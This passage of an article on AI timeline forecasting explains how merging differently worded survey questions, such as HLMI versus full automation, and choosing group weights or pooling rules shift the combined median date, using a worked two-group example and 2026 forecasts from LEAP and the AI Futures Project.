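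The central date moved when Adamczewski treated HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question, gave them equal weight and took the median. The combined chance reached 20 percent in 2048, 50 percent in 2073 and 80 percent in 2103. The 50 percent date was 26 years later than the HLMI headline. Equal weighting was also a choice. More than two-thirds of the answers concerned HLMI, so pooling them without reweighting would have given an earlier date.

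Adamczewski has moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that using the median is. Neither choice removes the disagreement in the data. For 2048, the middle half of the merged answers ran from a 1 percent chance to a 60 percent chance. The band around the original average curve is narrow because a large sample measures the average precisely, but readers can easily mistake it for agreement. Quoting the 20 and 80 percent dates together, as Adamczewski recommends, gives a better idea of what the researchers think than quoting one year.

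### Two groups and two weights

To compare the effect of wording with the effect of weights, suppose group A gives AGI a 5 percent chance by 2030, 30 percent by 2040 and 50 percent by 2050. Group B gives 50, 80 and 90 percent for the same years. The table shows the average of their probabilities under two different weights for group B.

| Chance of AGI by | Group A | Group B | Combined, weight 0.25 on B | Combined, weight 0.5 on B |
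|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 50% | 16% | 27.5% |
| 2040 | 30% | 80% | 42.5% | 55% |
| 2050 | 50% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Year the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2030 | about 2044 | about 2038 |

With linear interpolation between the dates, doubling B's weight moves the median about six years earlier. The pooling rule matters less here. With equal weights, averaging log-odds also gives about 2038, and averaging the two medians gives 2040. The rules differ more for the early years, as in the survey. For 2030, averaging log-odds gives 19 percent and averaging probabilities gives 27.5 percent.

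In the survey, changing the form of the answer moved the date by 17 years, nearly three times as much as doubling B's weight does in the example. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years. No set of weights could move the example's date that far, since its combined median must lie between 2030 and 2050. Weights matter more when the groups' forecasts are further apart, as those of the AI Futures Project and LEAP's experts are, and can then move the date by decades.

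### Answers to different questions

Suppose now that A and B have the same beliefs. Both think that machines will probably be able to do every task by 2030 and every occupation by 2050. An analyst asks group A about occupations and group B about tasks, and gets the answers in the table. The groups appear to disagree by twenty years, so the analyst may put a lot of work into test questions to decide which group to trust. The combined date is 2038 or 2044, depending on how the analyst weights the groups, but neither date is anyone's forecast of either event.

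Weights cannot fix this, because they are meant to reflect how much each forecaster knows. The analyst has to translate the answers into forecasts of the same event before combining them. Suppose the groups do hold different beliefs, the target is the automation of occupations, and B, who answered about tasks, expects occupations to follow ten years later. B's curve then shifts by ten years, to 50 percent by 2040 and 80 percent by 2050. With equal weights, the combined median moves from 2038 to 2044, as much as halving B's weight moved it. The weights also matter less after the translation. Cutting B's weight to 0.25 now moves the date only from 2044 to about 2047.

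The translation is only as accurate as the assumed delay. The delay between HLMI and full automation should logically be near zero, but the survey's two dates imply 69 years. An analyst who can't defend a figure for the delay should publish both dates. It would be better still to ask every forecaster both questions, show them their two answers, and let them revise one or explain the gap. AI Impacts put the two questions to separate groups, which is the right design for detecting a wording effect, but it meant that nobody had to reconcile the dates.

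Answers to some differently worded questions can reasonably be pooled. Asking for a year and asking for a probability both elicit the same belief about the same event, so averaging the results may cancel some of the bias in each. Adamczewski's merger of the tasks and occupations questions relies on the same reasoning, but those questions may not describe one event. If they do, 2073 is a fair compromise between two flawed measurements, but if respondents understood them as different events, it has the same defect as the combined date in the example.

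The dates that companies, panels and forecasting groups published in 2026 refer to events that differ much more than HLMI and full automation do. LEAP's 2050 is the expected date of a panel vote on AGI, while the AI Futures Project's 2027 is for AI that replaces human researchers inside a company. An analyst could convert both to dates for the same event by asking each group how long it expects the remaining steps to take. The "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026* is undefined, so it can't be converted and should stay out of the pool.
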